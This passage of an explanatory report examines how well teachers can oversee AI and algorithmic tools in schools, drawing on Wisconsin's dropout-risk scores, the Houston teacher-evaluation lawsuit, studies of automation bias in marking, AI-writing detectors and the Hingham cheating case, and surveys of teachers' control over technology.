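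The red label was easy to misread too. Nearly 97% of low-risk (green) students graduated on time, compared with just under 70% of high-risk (red) students. Red students were therefore about ten times as likely as green ones not to graduate on time, but most of them still graduated on time. Two Black high school students wrote in The Markup's *We're Not Living a Predicted Life* (2023) that the predictions were wrong nearly three-quarters of the time. That figure can only describe the high-risk predictions, since the low-risk ones were nearly always right. The two students had learned about DEWS from a reporter, so they had had no chance to tell their school that a label was wrong.

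False alarms were also 42 percentage points more common for Black students than for White students, and 18 points more common for Hispanic students. These figures come from the state's own analysis, and Privacy International's *Wisconsin schools use early warning system to identify potential dropouts* repeats them. Yet Perdomo and colleagues found that the scores were more accurate for non-White students, and that a school helping the lowest scorers first would prioritize White students over non-White students at equal risk.

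These findings seem to contradict each other, but both can be true if the false-alarm rate means the share of eventual graduates whom the system had labelled high-risk. The table shows how, using Wisconsin's graduation rates for Black and White students and invented numbers of labels:

| | 100 Black students | 100 White students |
|---|---|---|
| Graduate on time | 71 | 94 |
| Receive a high-risk label | 50 | 5 |
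| Receive the label but graduate on time | 28 | 4 |
| False alarms, as a share of all who graduate | 39% | 4% |
| Share of labelled students who graduate | 56% | 80% |

In this example, Black students who will graduate are far more likely to be labelled high-risk than White students who will graduate. But a high-risk label is also more likely to be correct for a Black student than for a White one. A counsellor who knew only the false-alarm rates might start ignoring high-risk labels for Black students, and some who needed help would not get it. To oversee DEWS well, she would need several error rates and an explanation of how they relate to each other. Principals and other educators told reporters that they had received little training on how the system generated its predictions, according to The Markup's *Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin's Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm*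 (2023).

### Whether the scores helped anyone

Perdomo and colleagues also tested whether the labels helped students graduate. The state set the cutoff at a score of 78.5, adjusted for the margin of error, so students just below it got a red label and nearly identical students just above it got a yellow one. If red labels brought useful help, the students just below the cutoff should have graduated more often. Among 1,888 students close to the cutoff, the red label raised on-time graduation by an estimated 5 percentage points or so, but the 95% confidence interval ran from a 2-point fall to a 12-point rise. The Markup had earlier reported, from prepublication findings, that DEWS had no effect. The published estimate is less definite, because it leaves open the possibility that the labels helped a little.

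One reason for the doubt is that nobody tracked what schools did. The state recommended that schools look at high-risk students first, but *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points out that the state gave no prescriptive guidance on how to act on the scores and collected no systematic data on what help students received. If one counsellor arranged tutoring for her red students and another only phoned their parents, the state couldn't find out which worked better.

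Staff may also have learned little from the scores. Perdomo and colleagues found that adding a student's own test scores, absences and discipline record to the characteristics of his school and district improved the predictions only slightly. Five schools accounted for 10% of the state's dropouts. A counsellor in one of those schools could tell without an algorithm that many of her students were at risk, but she probably lacked the staff and money to help them.

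The Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction withdrew the DEWS scores on 12 October 2023, telling districts it wanted to explore tools that met the current needs of staff and students. In August 2026, it was still evaluating the system's future. In 2024–25, 92% of students graduated on time, the highest rate since the current measure began in 2009–10, according to the department's *New, certified student data available on DPI's WISEdash Public Portal*. There is no obvious sign that students suffered without DEWS, but the graduation rate doesn't show that dropping it helped, because many other things affect graduation.

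### The Houston teachers who couldn't check their own scores

Teachers in Houston, Texas, had even less information about the software that scored their own work. From 2011, their school district rated many of them with software from the company SAS that compared the growth in their students' test scores with the state average. The software used a statistical method called value-added modelling, which is older than today's AI. For two years, the result made up half of a teacher's appraisal, and the district set a goal of removing at least 85% of the teachers it rated ineffective.

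The teachers' union sued. In May 2017, the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas allowed the union's main claim to proceed, that the district had denied teachers a fair process (*Amended Summary Judgment Opinion*, 2017). Most of the teachers had a legal right to keep their jobs for at least the length of their contracts, so the Constitution entitled them to enough detail about the reasons for a dismissal to show any error. The score could contain errors, from mistyped data to faults in the code, but SAS treated its software as a trade secret and showed it to neither the teachers nor the district. The district never audited the scores. The union's expert had far more access than any teacher but still couldn't reproduce them.

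Correcting a known mistake was difficult too. The district told teachers that changing one score would mean paying SAS to run the whole analysis again, which might change everyone else's score.

The Houston court relied on a 1982 case about two air traffic controllers who lost their jobs over drug tests. Their samples had been destroyed, so the controllers couldn't have them retested. They knew how the testing laboratory worked and could question its director, but an appeals court decided this wasn't enough without the samples. The Houston court thought the teachers were in the same position, because the district had given them a general description of the method but no way to check their own results. The court said SAS could keep its secrets, but the district couldn't then use secret scores to dismiss people without a fair process.

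The district also argued that a human would review each case, because a hearing officer could give the score as much or as little weight as he liked. The court replied that it "beggars belief" that an officer could freely disregard the score that the district used to define an ineffective teacher. Review by a hearing officer offers little protection if he can't verify the score and his employer wants him to act on it.

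The court rejected the union's other claims, including that the scores were too poor a measure to use at all, because the Constitution allows governments to use "blunt tools". It never made a final decision on whether the district had broken the law, because the two sides settled that October (Loewus, 2017, *Houston District Settles Lawsuit With Teachers' Union Over Value-Added Scores*). According to the AFT, the union's national parent, the district agreed not to dismiss teachers over value-added scores that they couldn't independently test or challenge.

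A student who gets a bad mark doesn't have the same legal protection as a teacher who loses her job. But the court's reasoning is useful for judging AI in schools, because it shows that a description of how a system works is different from the means to check a result. A teacher can re-mark an essay but can't recalculate a score that depends on the records of thousands of students, so someone else has to check the systems that produce such scores.

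### What teachers can see of students' use

Products differ most in how much of students' conversations they show teachers. Khan Academy, a non-profit that makes online lessons, shows teachers a great deal of what students do with its AI tutor, Khanmigo. In its partner districts, teachers can see how much each student has used the tutor and whether the student finished assigned activities. They can get an AI summary of the topics a student discussed or read the full conversations. They also get an email whenever the moderation system flags a conversation.

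Google gives most of the information about students' use of Gemini to administrators. They can search and export students' conversations (Google, 2025) and decide how long to keep them. In July 2025, Ditch That Textbook, a newsletter for teachers, reported finding no place where teachers could monitor Gemini conversations as they happened. Competitors such as SchoolAI, MagicSchool and Brisk Teaching offered teachers transcripts, summaries and flags. Google has since added some information for teachers. eWeek's *Gemini Study Notebooks Are Coming to Google Classroom* reports that teachers who assign an AI study notebook based on their class materials can see where students may need more help.

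Some AI use leaves no record that anyone at the school can check. In 2025, Google kept no prompts or responses from the AI features inside apps such as Gmail, so even an administrator couldn't look them up. A school that searched only its students' Gemini conversations would underestimate how much help they were getting from AI.

Many dashboard figures are also weak evidence of learning. Kadir and colleagues point out that clicks, completed tasks and time spent can describe a student's activity without showing how well he reasons. A student who spends 40 minutes with an AI tutor may be thinking hard about photosynthesis or rephrasing the same question until the tutor gives him the answer. The teacher has to read what the student typed to find out which.

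### Why more data is not always better

Most teachers already lack the time to read all their students' conversations with AI. A dashboard that adds ten charts gives them even more to read, and they may well read the charts, which are quicker, instead of the more informative conversations.

Giving teachers more data also reduces students' privacy. One attraction of an AI tutor is that students can ask it questions they would be embarrassed to ask in class, but they may not ask if they know their teacher can read every word. Teachers worry about privacy too. In *ClassMind*, Qu, Wen and colleagues (2025) surveyed 75 American teachers about AI that would watch their lessons and comment on them, and 68% named privacy and data protection as a concern, more than named any other. Teachers can raise such concerns with their employer or union, but a 12-year-old can't easily refuse an AI tutor that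 the school uses in maths lessons.

The law limits what data schools can collect and who can look at it. EU data protection law requires schools to collect personal data only for a specific purpose, to collect no more than that purpose requires, and to delete the data when it is no longer needed. Under US federal law, a school generally needs parental consent to share a student's records with a staff member who has no legitimate educational interest in them. A maths teacher has a good reason to read her students' chatbot conversations about fractions, but a much weaker one to read what they told a chatbot in another class about their parents' divorce.

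Protecting privacy can make oversight worse, even in a product designed for both. Students can send Khanmigo a photo of a maths problem, but *How do I view my child's Khanmigo chat history?* tells parents that Khan Academy doesn't store the images, to protect students' privacy. The chat history instead shows an icon and a short description written by AI. If Khanmigo misreads a minus sign in the photo and explains the wrong problem correctly, an adult who reads the conversation later may not notice. Khan Academy's choice is still reasonable, because children's photos can include faces, names and bedrooms, and a misread minus sign usually does little harm.

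Schools therefore have to decide which information is worth having, and Kadir and colleagues offer a sensible way to do so, based on the app sketches they studied. They argue that "epistemic visibility without governance is incomplete", meaning roughly that showing a teacher what students think isn't enough unless somebody has also settled what she may do about it. One app would have reported students' misunderstandings about particles to the teacher. Its sketch mentioned privacy but didn't specify whether she could change the AI's guidance to students. Another let the teacher choose which chemistry concepts to test but included no protection for the resulting data on students' mistakes.

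They advise naming the decision that each piece of information serves, such as editing feedback, reviewing a diagnosis or releasing a grade. Nobody has tested this advice in schools, but it fits what happened in Wisconsin, where schools received a colour for every student and had no agreed response to it. The advice also gives schools a reason to collect less, since data that serves no decision reduces students' privacy without benefiting them.

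### When the student uses a chatbot at home

Oversight is hardest when students use a general chatbot at home on their own accounts, which is very common. If a 15-year-old writes a history essay this way, his teacher sees only the finished essay. She doesn't know which chatbot he used, what it told him, or whether he used one at all.

His parents may know slightly more. *A Principal and a Student Reviewed the New ChatGPT for Teens* (Weldon) reports that OpenAI launched the product on 18 August 2026 with tools that give parents more oversight. It runs on personal accounts and not through school districts, so the school has no access. *ChatGPT's 'Teen Mode' Is Unsafe for Students, Report Concludes* (Klein, 2026) reports that researchers found it didn't notify parents of unsafe interactions promptly. Even a prompt safety alert wouldn't show who wrote the second paragraph of the essay.

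Teachers could ask students to hand in their chatbot conversations along with their essays. EdSurge's *A New Classroom Use for Artificial Intelligence* describes growing interest in assessing these conversations, because some of students' reasoning now happens there, out of the teacher's view. This works well with students who are willing to share, but students decide what to hand in and can leave out a conversation in which the chatbot wrote the conclusion. Schools also can't reasonably demand access to private accounts that students may use to talk about their health or their friends.

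She could instead spend five minutes asking him about the essay. If he can explain why he blames the alliance system for the war, she learns that he understands his argument, which is what she most needs to know as his teacher. Doing this for all 150 of her students would take twelve and a half hours, so she would have to choose a few. She would also learn about the student but not the chatbot. If the chatbot gave him a false date that he left out of the essay, neither may find out.

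No dashboard could solve this without monitoring students at home, which would do far more harm than a false date. A school that wants teachers to oversee the AI students use for homework has to set that homework on a product whose conversations teachers can read. For anything else students do with AI at home, teachers can judge the work, but the school can't count them as a check on the chatbot.

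## Whether teachers notice when AI is wrong

Even a teacher who has read the whole essay and has plenty of time can approve a wrong mark from an AI without noticing the error. She can also change a mark that was right. A fair test of how well teachers check AI has to count both kinds of mistake.

### Accepting bad advice and rejecting good advice

Suppose an AI system gives an essay 5 out of 10 for lacking evidence, but the teacher has just read two well-chosen quotations in it. If she leaves the 5 because she assumes the score must be justified, she is showing automation bias. The opposite tendency is algorithm aversion, which PsyPost, a psychology news site, describes as distrusting computer programs entirely. It can be milder, as when a teacher raises a correct 5 to a 7 mainly because she doesn't believe software can judge an essay.

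A simple model shows how the two mistakes add up. Suppose the AI errs at rate *e*. The teacher corrects a share *d* of its errors and wrongly changes a share *f* of its correct outputs. The errors left at the end are the ones she missed plus the ones she introduced:

final error rate = *e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

Suppose an AI gives 1,000 marks and 50 of them (5%) are wrong. If a teacher corrects half of the wrong marks, 25 errors remain. If she also changes 2% of the 950 correct marks to wrong ones, she adds 19 errors. The total is then 44, or 4.4%, only six fewer than before she checked. If she wrongly changes 3% of the correct marks, the error rate rises to 5.35%, which is higher than if she had approved every mark without checking.

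She improves on the AI only if *f* is smaller than *ed*/(1 − *e*), which is about 2.6% in this example. If the AI is wrong 20% of the time, she can wrongly change up to 12.5% of its correct marks without making the results less accurate overall. If it is wrong 1% of the time, that limit falls to 0.5%. A teacher whose checking improves the results of an inaccurate tool can therefore make an accurate tool's results worse by checking in the same way.

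The model weights all errors equally, though some matter more than others. A teacher who changes one undeserved fail to a pass may do more good than she does harm by making ten other marks half a point less accurate. The model also assumes that every piece of work has a right mark, which is truer of a maths quiz than of a history essay.

### When teachers check a wrong score

The best direct evidence on marking comes from Greece. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) gave 1,339 working teachers one student exercise each, in their own subject, with a deliberately wrong suggested score of 5 out of 10. Teachers could see a list of which of the student's five answers were correct, so a fair mark was easy to work out. The suggested score was too harsh for some exercises, which had four correct answers and deserved an 8, and too lenient for the rest,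 which had one correct answer and deserved a 2.

The researchers told some teachers that a colleague had given the 5, and others that an AI system had. The two groups otherwise saw the same thing, so any difference between them comes from the label. Each teacher then gave a mark. The table shows how far these marks were from the fair mark on average. A teacher who kept the 5 would be three points away.

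| Suggested score | Teachers told a colleague gave it | Teachers told an AI gave it |
|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (5 instead of 8) | 1.4 points away | 1.6 points away |
| Too lenient (5 instead of 2) | 1.9 points away | 1.8 points away |

The AI label made teachers' marks about 22% less accurate when the score was too harsh, after adjusting for differences between the teachers. When the score was too lenient, the difference was small and could easily be due to chance.

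The effect of the label is only about 0.3 points on a ten-point scale. More worryingly, teachers left roughly half of a three-point error in place regardless of who had supposedly made it, even though the list left them little marking to do. Goulas and colleagues found strong anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has already seen. Some teachers may have had other reasons for not fully correcting the score, such as reluctance to give any student a 2. No group marked the same work without a suggested score, so the experiment can't show exactly how much of the remaining error came from anchoring.

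Teachers might do better in real life, because the study's only reward for taking part was a 50-cent donation to charity and no student's grade depended on the answer. They might also do worse, because real essays don't come with a list of what is correct, and teachers mark many of them in a row under time pressure.

AI marking may often be too harsh. FutureEd's *From the Field* describes a study by the testing organisation ETS in which human markers gave 732 essays the top score of 6, while GPT-4o, a model from 2024, gave that score to three. ETS hadn't shown the model any marked examples, so a newer or better-prepared system might mark less harshly. But if a school's marking tool is too harsh, its typical error is one that the Greek teachers were more likely to leave in place when they thought it came from an AI.

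The AI label had a clear effect among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree, taught humanities or felt confident with technology. It had little or no effect among the others. These comparisons are less certain than the main result because some of the estimates overlap. Years of teaching experience made no significant difference. The experiment gives schools no reason to think that their keenest users of technology, whom they might choose to oversee AI, would catch more errors.

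Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers let the harsh AI score stand because they thought the AI was competent. This explanation is less well supported than the result, because teachers in the same survey rated the AI's ability below the human colleague's in both the harsh and lenient cases.

### When tutors judge with and without AI

Each Greek teacher made one decision, which isn't enough to estimate how often a person rejects good advice. In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) had 47 trained tutors and 48 members of the public judge whether a tutor had praised a student effectively, for example by recognising the student's effort instead of just saying "good job". They judged 20 examples without AI and 20 with each of several kinds of AI help. The researchers set the AI's accuracy at 80%, so four of every 20 suggestions were wrong.

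The tutors were about 22 years old on average and weren't schoolteachers, but the task is similar to reviewing AI comments on students' work. The table shows how often they were wrong:

| What the tutors saw | Wrong when the AI was wrong | Wrong when the AI was right | Wrong overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI suggestion | 52% | 25% | 30% |
| The AI's answer | 66% | 21% | 30% |
| The AI's answer and its written reasons | 75% | 16% | 27% |
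| For comparison, the AI alone | 100% | 0% | 20% |

Tutors who could see the AI's answers corrected 34% of its errors but changed 21% of its correct answers to wrong ones. In the model, these rates raise an AI error rate of 20% to a final error rate of 30%. At that correction rate, the tutors would have had to change no more than 8.5% of the correct answers to avoid adding errors overall.

The first column shows automation bias, because tutors got more of these examples wrong when they saw the AI's mistaken answer than when they judged alone. But they got half of them wrong even without AI. The AI tended to fail on examples that people also find hard, so human checks are least reliable where the AI is most likely to be wrong.

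Written explanations made people more likely to follow the AI, both when it was right and when it was wrong. A teacher who gets no explanation has less to check, but a fluent explanation of a wrong mark may persuade her to accept it. Researchers at the University of Queensland, Yale and Curtin University have registered an experiment, *How Context Shapes Teachers’ Use of AI Grading*, to study how explanations affect schoolteachers.

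Training in tutoring had mixed effects. When they saw only the AI's answer, tutors accepted fewer of its errors than the public did (66% against 76%), but they also rejected more of its correct answers (21% against 13%). The public was more accurate overall. At these rates, tutors would be more accurate than the public only if the AI were wrong more than about 43% of the time.

The experiment probably makes the tutors look somewhat worse than they are. They spent only about six seconds on each example when they saw just the AI's answer. The "right" answers came from three experts, and two of them sometimes disagreed. Chen and colleagues also ensured that the AI's first five suggestions were correct so that participants wouldn't lose confidence in it, which may have encouraged them to trust it too much.

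AI help can still improve people's work. In a medical education study, *Improving Medical Assessment Validity with Generative AI*, teachers classified exam questions more accurately with help from an AI that was right 95% of the time. In a university trial with 354 students, *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (2026), students revised their essays better when the people giving feedback had seen AI suggestions. These results are good reasons to give teachers AI suggestions, but they don't show that teachers notice when a suggestion is wrong.

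### What teachers change in AI feedback

Teachers often send AI-drafted feedback without changing it. *Understanding Teacher Revisions of Large Language Model-Generated Feedback* (Borchers, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,349 comments that an AI system had drafted for 117 teachers. The comments came from controlled studies and ordinary classroom use, in settings that included Brazilian high schools and universities. The teachers sent 78% of the comments unchanged. About half of the teachers never changed a comment, while the most active tenth changed about two-thirds or more of theirs.

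The data can't show whether teachers were rubber-stamping the AI's drafts, because the researchers didn't count how many were wrong. Teachers had also made the main judgment themselves, by labelling each student's answer as correct, partly correct or incorrect before the AI wrote anything. Many of the teachers who never edited may have seen only a few comments, since the average was fewer than 12.

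When teachers edited comments, they mostly shortened them, from an average of 48 words to 41, and often replaced an explanation with a simple correction. This may help students who wouldn't read a long comment, or it may remove the part they needed. A school can't use the number of edits to measure how many errors its teachers catch, because a teacher who trims every comment for style would have a high count even if she never noticed an error.

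### AI-writing detectors

Mistakes by AI-writing detectors are particularly hard to notice, because the teacher has to judge how a student wrote something when she wasn't there. She can check the page to see whether a marking tool overlooked a quotation, but the page may not show whether AI wrote the essay.

The leading detectors now do very well on simple cases. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) tested two of them, Pangram and GPTZero, on 200 texts by people and a set by recent AI models, and both classified every text correctly. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) ran the same two detectors on university admissions essays written before ChatGPT. The detectors rarely labelled these essays AI-written, but their error rate was higher when the researchers also counted the label "mixed" as an accusation.

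Detectors have much more trouble with writing that is partly human and partly AI. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) tested two detectors, Pangram and GPTZero, on summaries of research papers from 2013 to 2015. Neither flagged any of the originals. After an AI system had lightly edited the summaries, Pangram flagged 64% and GPTZero 38%. With papers from 2023 to 2025, Pangram flagged 80% of the lightly edited summaries and GPTZero 49%.

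Detectors can also disagree with each other. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) compared Pangram and GPTZero on 1,000 newspaper articles, half of which Pangram had labelled as AI-written. They disagreed on 118, and in 108 of these Pangram's label was AI and GPTZero's was human.

A teacher could easily misread a flag as proof of cheating. Suppose 150 students hand in essays. Fifteen had AI write the whole essay, 30 wrote their own and had AI polish the wording, and 105 used no AI. A detector that catches all 15, flags 64% of the polished essays and wrongly flags 1% of the rest will flag about 35 students, about 20 of whom wrote their own essays. If the school allows students to polish their wording with AI, more than half of the flagged students did nothing wrong, even though the vendor can truthfully advertise a false-alarm rate of 1% on essays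 written without AI.

None of these tests used ordinary school homework, which is often short. *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* (2026) warns that accuracy falls sharply on short texts, and that error rates may differ for second-language writers. It recommends looking at how the student wrote the text, for instance through keystroke records, and having institutions agree on rules instead of leaving them to each teacher.

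### Whether teachers can recognise AI text unaided

Teachers can't rely on their own judgement of whether writing is AI-generated to correct a detector's mistakes. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a review of research on how well people recognise AI content, includes a test in which 60 trainee teachers tried to tell essays in the style of 17-year-olds from AI-written ones. They were right 49.9% of the time, about what they would get by guessing. *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025) cites another study in which new teachers generally couldn't tell AI essays from those of students learning English.

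Trainee teachers were little better at recognising AI-written feedback on a maths learning goal. In *AI, Expert or Peer?* (2025), 273 of them each read one message and guessed whether an expert, a fellow trainee or an AI system had written it. Only 36% of those given an AI message guessed correctly, compared with the third or so expected by chance. Their guesses were related to the length of the message. But when they revised their work, they used more of the feedback if it was of higher quality. This is mildly encouraging for marking, where a teacher needs to judge whether a comment is good but not who wrote it.

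Some people are very good at recognising AI text. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025), five heavy users judged whether articles were written by people or by AI. According to *Beyond Detection* (2026), their majority vote was wrong on only one article in 300, and they did well even when the AI had paraphrased its text to sound more human. Five people voting on published-style articles is very different from one teacher judging a 15-year-old's homework, but the result suggests that the skill comes from using AI a lot for writing, and some teachers may acquire it that way.

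### The evidence in Hingham

A teacher in Hingham, Massachusetts, did more than trust an AI detector. In December 2023, officials at Hingham High School decided that two students had cheated on a history project about the basketball player Kareem Abdul-Jabbar. When the students submitted their script through Turnitin, a plagiarism-checking website, it flagged parts as AI-generated.

Their teacher, Susan Petrie, checked the document's revision history. It showed that one of the students had spent about 52 minutes in the document, while other students had spent seven to nine hours, according to the AI Incident Database, which collects reports of harm involving AI. She also ran the script through two more tools, and both indicated AI use. She said that large chunks of text had been cut and pasted from an AI writing tool. Fisher Phillips' *Court Backs School in AI Cheating Case* reports that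 some of the sources didn't exist, including a history of basketball by "Robert Lee" and a book by "Jane Doe".

The invented books were much better evidence than the detector flags or the short revision history, because the teacher could look them up and find that they didn't exist. Detectors that analyse the same text may make the same mistake, so a second or third flag adds less than the first. A student who drafts in another program and pastes in the result will also have a short revision history. Together with the pasted text and the missing hours, the invented books made a strong case that didn't depend on any detector's accuracy.

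The student received a Saturday detention and a zero for parts of the project, though he was allowed to redo it. His parents sued and asked the court to order a B for the course. They argued that the school handbook for that year didn't mention AI, The Washington Times (2024) reported. Levenson (2024), in *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs’ Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, refused to order the change while the case continued. Goldman, in *High School Can Discipline Student for Undisclosed Use of Generative AI*, quotes the judge as writing that it "strains credulity" to suppose the student thought copying AI text without credit was honest. The ruling was preliminary and didn't decide how accurate detectors are, but it shows that a teacher can check a detector's output well when the student has left other traces. A student who retypes AI text slowly and checks the sources would leave far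 fewer traces.

### What teachers know that AI doesn't

Teachers catch some AI errors, especially those they can recognise because they know their students. Walkington, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Should there be a teacher in-the-loop?*, watched seven middle school maths teachers use ChatGPT to rewrite textbook problems around their students' interests. The study, led from Southern Methodist University in Texas, covered 143 problems, which the teachers assigned to 521 students.

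The teachers corrected many things that were grammatical and mathematically possible but wrong for the class. One objected that "You cannot have half a coin." After ChatGPT turned a problem about a plane into one about a car, another asked for a driver who obeyed the speed limit. Teachers also replaced curtain rods with something 12-year-olds might buy, and objected to a problem that tracked a person's weight. ChatGPT also suggested Minecraft for a lesson on circles, although the game is made almost entirely of square blocks (Aniefuna, *What Happens When AI Suggests Minecraft for a Lesson on Circles?*).

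When teachers didn't know enough about a game or a brand, such as how much a YouTube subscription cost, they asked ChatGPT, which meant relying on the AI to check its own work. Some mistakes reached students, a few of whom complained about unrealistic prices, such as headphones that cost too much. Students rated the problems about 2.5 out of 5 for interest, partly because they wanted references to their own favourite games and singers. One teacher can't provide those for a whole class.

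The work took about four minutes a problem, or 40 minutes for one new version of a typical ten-problem assignment. The researchers had hoped for four versions of each problem but found this untenable. Walkington has since said the effort hasn't shrunk over three years, even with training, according to EdSurge's *Why a Teacher in the Loop Isn’t Optional in the Classroom*.

The study shows what kinds of errors teachers notice, but not what share of errors they catch. The researchers paid and trained the teachers, sat with them and asked them to explain their choices, which probably made the teachers more careful than usual. Walkington and colleagues also cite earlier research in which teachers struggled to find mistakes in AI-written maths problems. They warn that putting a teacher in the loop doesn't ensure that the teacher will monitor the AI, or do so effectively.

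Han (2026) argues in *Why teaching resists automation in an AI-inundated era* that schools can't hand teaching over to AI piece by piece because its tasks depend on one another. A teacher learns from marking what to explain next, and her knowledge of a student's confidence affects which comment will help him. An AI comment can therefore match the marking scheme and still be wrong for a particular student at that moment.

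The argument is convincing for essay feedback but less so for a vocabulary quiz, which a machine can mark without any information about the student. Han accepts that AI can help with limited tasks such as producing first drafts and finding materials. Some of the weaknesses Han describes, such as undervaluing good inferences in student work, may lessen as models improve. But even a much better model can't take into account that a student missed three weeks of lessons unless somebody gives it that information.

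Three in four of the Greek teachers whose comments expressed reservations about AI marking made the same point, worrying that it would overlook individual circumstances such as illness or learning difficulties. Knowing about these circumstances is very useful for deciding what help a student needs, but it is a more doubtful reason to change an exam mark. If the mark is supposed to describe the work, a teacher who raises a correct mark out of sympathy adds an error.

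Colonna argues that teachers lose insight into their students when they stop marking. If so, Han's argument implies that they also lose some of the knowledge that makes them good at checking AI.

### Guidance and training

Most American teachers have had to work out for themselves how to check AI. *Teachers Say Lack of AI Guidance Is a Major Problem* (Langreo, 2026) reports that 82% of the 2,069 teachers Gallup surveyed in February and March 2026 had received no formal guidance on using AI in their work, including 34% who had received no guidance and 48% who had received only informal guidance. The share with no guidance was 58% for grading and feedback and 69% for one-on-one teaching or tutoring.

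Joseph South of the education association ISTE+ASCD told Langreo that administrators haven't had time to figure AI out, and that it wasn't part of their own training. Colleges that train teachers are starting to respond. In its *AI Framework for Educator Preparation*, the American Association of Colleges for Teacher Education (AACTE) calls AI literacy an essential professional skill. It wants future teachers to recognise inaccurate output and bias, and calls for meaningful human oversight of all high-stakes decisions in education.

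These are sensible aims, but there is little evidence that training achieves them. Green found that it helps only partly. The more recent evidence is mixed, and none of it comes from teachers checking marks:

- In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, 93% of participants who had received a warning reported noticing errors in an AI's advice, compared with 82% of those who hadn't. The two groups gave similar estimates of how often the AI was wrong.
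- Puppart and Aru found that a short course in AI literacy did not reduce over-reliance on AI, according to *The harsh verdict gets a pass*, a web page on checking AI judgments.
- *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* concludes that people can learn to recognise AI writing, or at least learn when they can't. The second skill may be just as useful to a teacher who is deciding whether to accuse a student.

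Teachers' confidence is poor evidence of their skill. In the Greek experiment, teachers who felt confident with technology were among those who deferred most to the harsh AI score. A course could easily make teachers feel better prepared without helping them catch more errors, and a satisfaction survey wouldn't reveal this. The experiment's researchers plan to test whether simple, low-cost measures can change how teachers use AI. One of them told Monash University's *AI blind spot* (2026) that whether human oversight works "tends to get assumed instead of being tested".

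A good test of training would have teachers check a set of AI marks that includes known errors, before and after the course, and count both the errors they correct and the correct marks they wrongly change. Suppose a course makes teachers more suspicious of an AI that is wrong 5% of the time, so that they catch 70% of its errors instead of 50%. If they also wrongly change 3% of its correct marks instead of 2%, the final error rate falls only from 4.4% to 4.35%.

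## Whether teachers can refuse, change or override AI

A teacher who notices a wrong mark can help the student only if she can change it. Most marking tools let her do that, but they may make the same error in the next set of essays. Suppose an AI essay marker gives credit for direct quotations but ignores evidence that students put in their own words. Each week it marks five of her 30 essays too low, and she spends three minutes re-marking each one. Over a 36-week school year, she corrects 180 marks and spends nine hours on a single fault. If 20 teachers in her district do the same, they spend 180 hours in total, and the students of any teacher who doesn't notice the fault keep their low marks.

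She would save those nine hours if she could change the tool's instructions, or if the district stopped using it. Her influence over AI therefore has three levels:

- *Changing one output.* She replaces a 5 with a 7, or deletes a comment.
- *Changing how the tool behaves.* She tells it to credit paraphrased evidence, or gets the vendor to fix it.
- *Deciding whether the school uses it.* She helps to choose the tool, refuses to use it, or has it withdrawn.

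Rules on human oversight mostly concern single outputs. From December 2027, the EU AI Act will require that people overseeing a high-risk system can stop it or reject its outputs, but the school will still choose the system. A teacher can keep correcting the same mistake for years without anyone having to find out why it recurs.

### Control inside the classroom and outside it

Teachers have a lot of control over how they teach and much less over school policy and spending. The OECD's *Teacher leadership and autonomy*, a chapter on the 2024 TALIS survey, reports what lower secondary teachers said about their own classes and what principals said about teachers' role in running the school. These are averages across OECD countries:

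| Decision | Share of teachers | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|
| Designing and preparing lessons | 93% | Teachers who say they have substantial or full autonomy |
| Selecting teaching methods | 92% | The same |
| Selecting learning objectives | 71% | The same |
| Choosing learning materials | 77% | Teachers in schools where, according to the principal, teachers have significant responsibility for this |
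| Setting student assessment policies | 40% | The same |
| Allocating the school's budget | 6% | The same |
| Influencing education policy in their country | 24% | Teachers who say that teachers can do this |

None of these questions was specifically about AI, but the answers suggest which AI tools teachers can control. Nearly all teachers decide for themselves how to prepare lessons, which includes drafting a lesson plan with a chatbot. An AI marker that the school pays for and applies to every class involves assessment policy and the budget, which far fewer teachers control. Teachers may also be losing influence over assessment. The share working in schools where teachers help to set assessment policies fell by three percentage points between 2018 and 2024.

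Teachers have more say in choosing digital resources. In 40 of the 54 education systems with data, at least half of teachers work in schools where teachers have significant responsibility for how digital resources are used in teaching. 78% of teachers said their school gives staff opportunities to take part in decisions, but these can include a staff meeting about a new AI tutor held after the head teacher has signed the contract.

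How much influence American teachers appear to have depends heavily on whether minor influence is counted. *Teacher influence over school policies*, a table from the National Center for Education Statistics, does count it. In the 2020–21 federal survey it draws on, 84.9% of public school teachers said they had influence over their school's curriculum and 53.6% over its budget. The Economic Policy Institute, an American think tank, used the 2015–16 round of the survey to count only teachers who reported a great deal of influence. About 61% had that much influence over grading their students, but only 25.5% had it over the choice of textbooks and other materials. These data are old, but they describe quite well the position of the teacher with the faulty essay marker, who can usually decide the grade but not what she has to work with.

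In an earlier report covered by Tes, teachers in England said they had relatively high control over lesson planning and teaching methods but little over assessment and the collection of pupil data. AI marking is a form of assessment, and dashboards and risk scores depend on pupil data, so schools are introducing AI in some of the areas where teachers already had little control.

### Who chooses the technology

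People who argue that teachers should choose classroom technology often cite an old figure. eSchool News' *We need to start giving agency to educators instead of edtech vendors* (2026), an opinion piece, states that only 38% of teachers report being consulted when schools buy technology, while more than 60% think they should be the main decision-makers. These numbers appear to come from a survey of 4,300 teachers covered in THE Journal's *Teachers* (2015). In that survey, 38% had a role in such decisions and 63% wanted to be in charge of them. The survey took place seven years before ChatGPT came out, so it can't show how often schools consult teachers about AI. The two organisations behind it, an online marketplace for teachers and a company that helps education technology businesses grow, also had an interest in the subject.

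Consultation is also a weak test, because a district can consult teachers and then ignore what they say. EdWeek Market Brief's *K-12 Administrators Often Ignore Teacher Product Recommendations* reports that more than half of district leaders rarely adopt a product districtwide on the suggestion of teachers who have tested it, although teachers remain highly influential in some areas of purchasing. A district may have good reasons to reject a recommendation, such as cost or a security problem teachers couldn't see. Still, teachers who have used a product with their students know things about it that a sales demonstration doesn't reveal.

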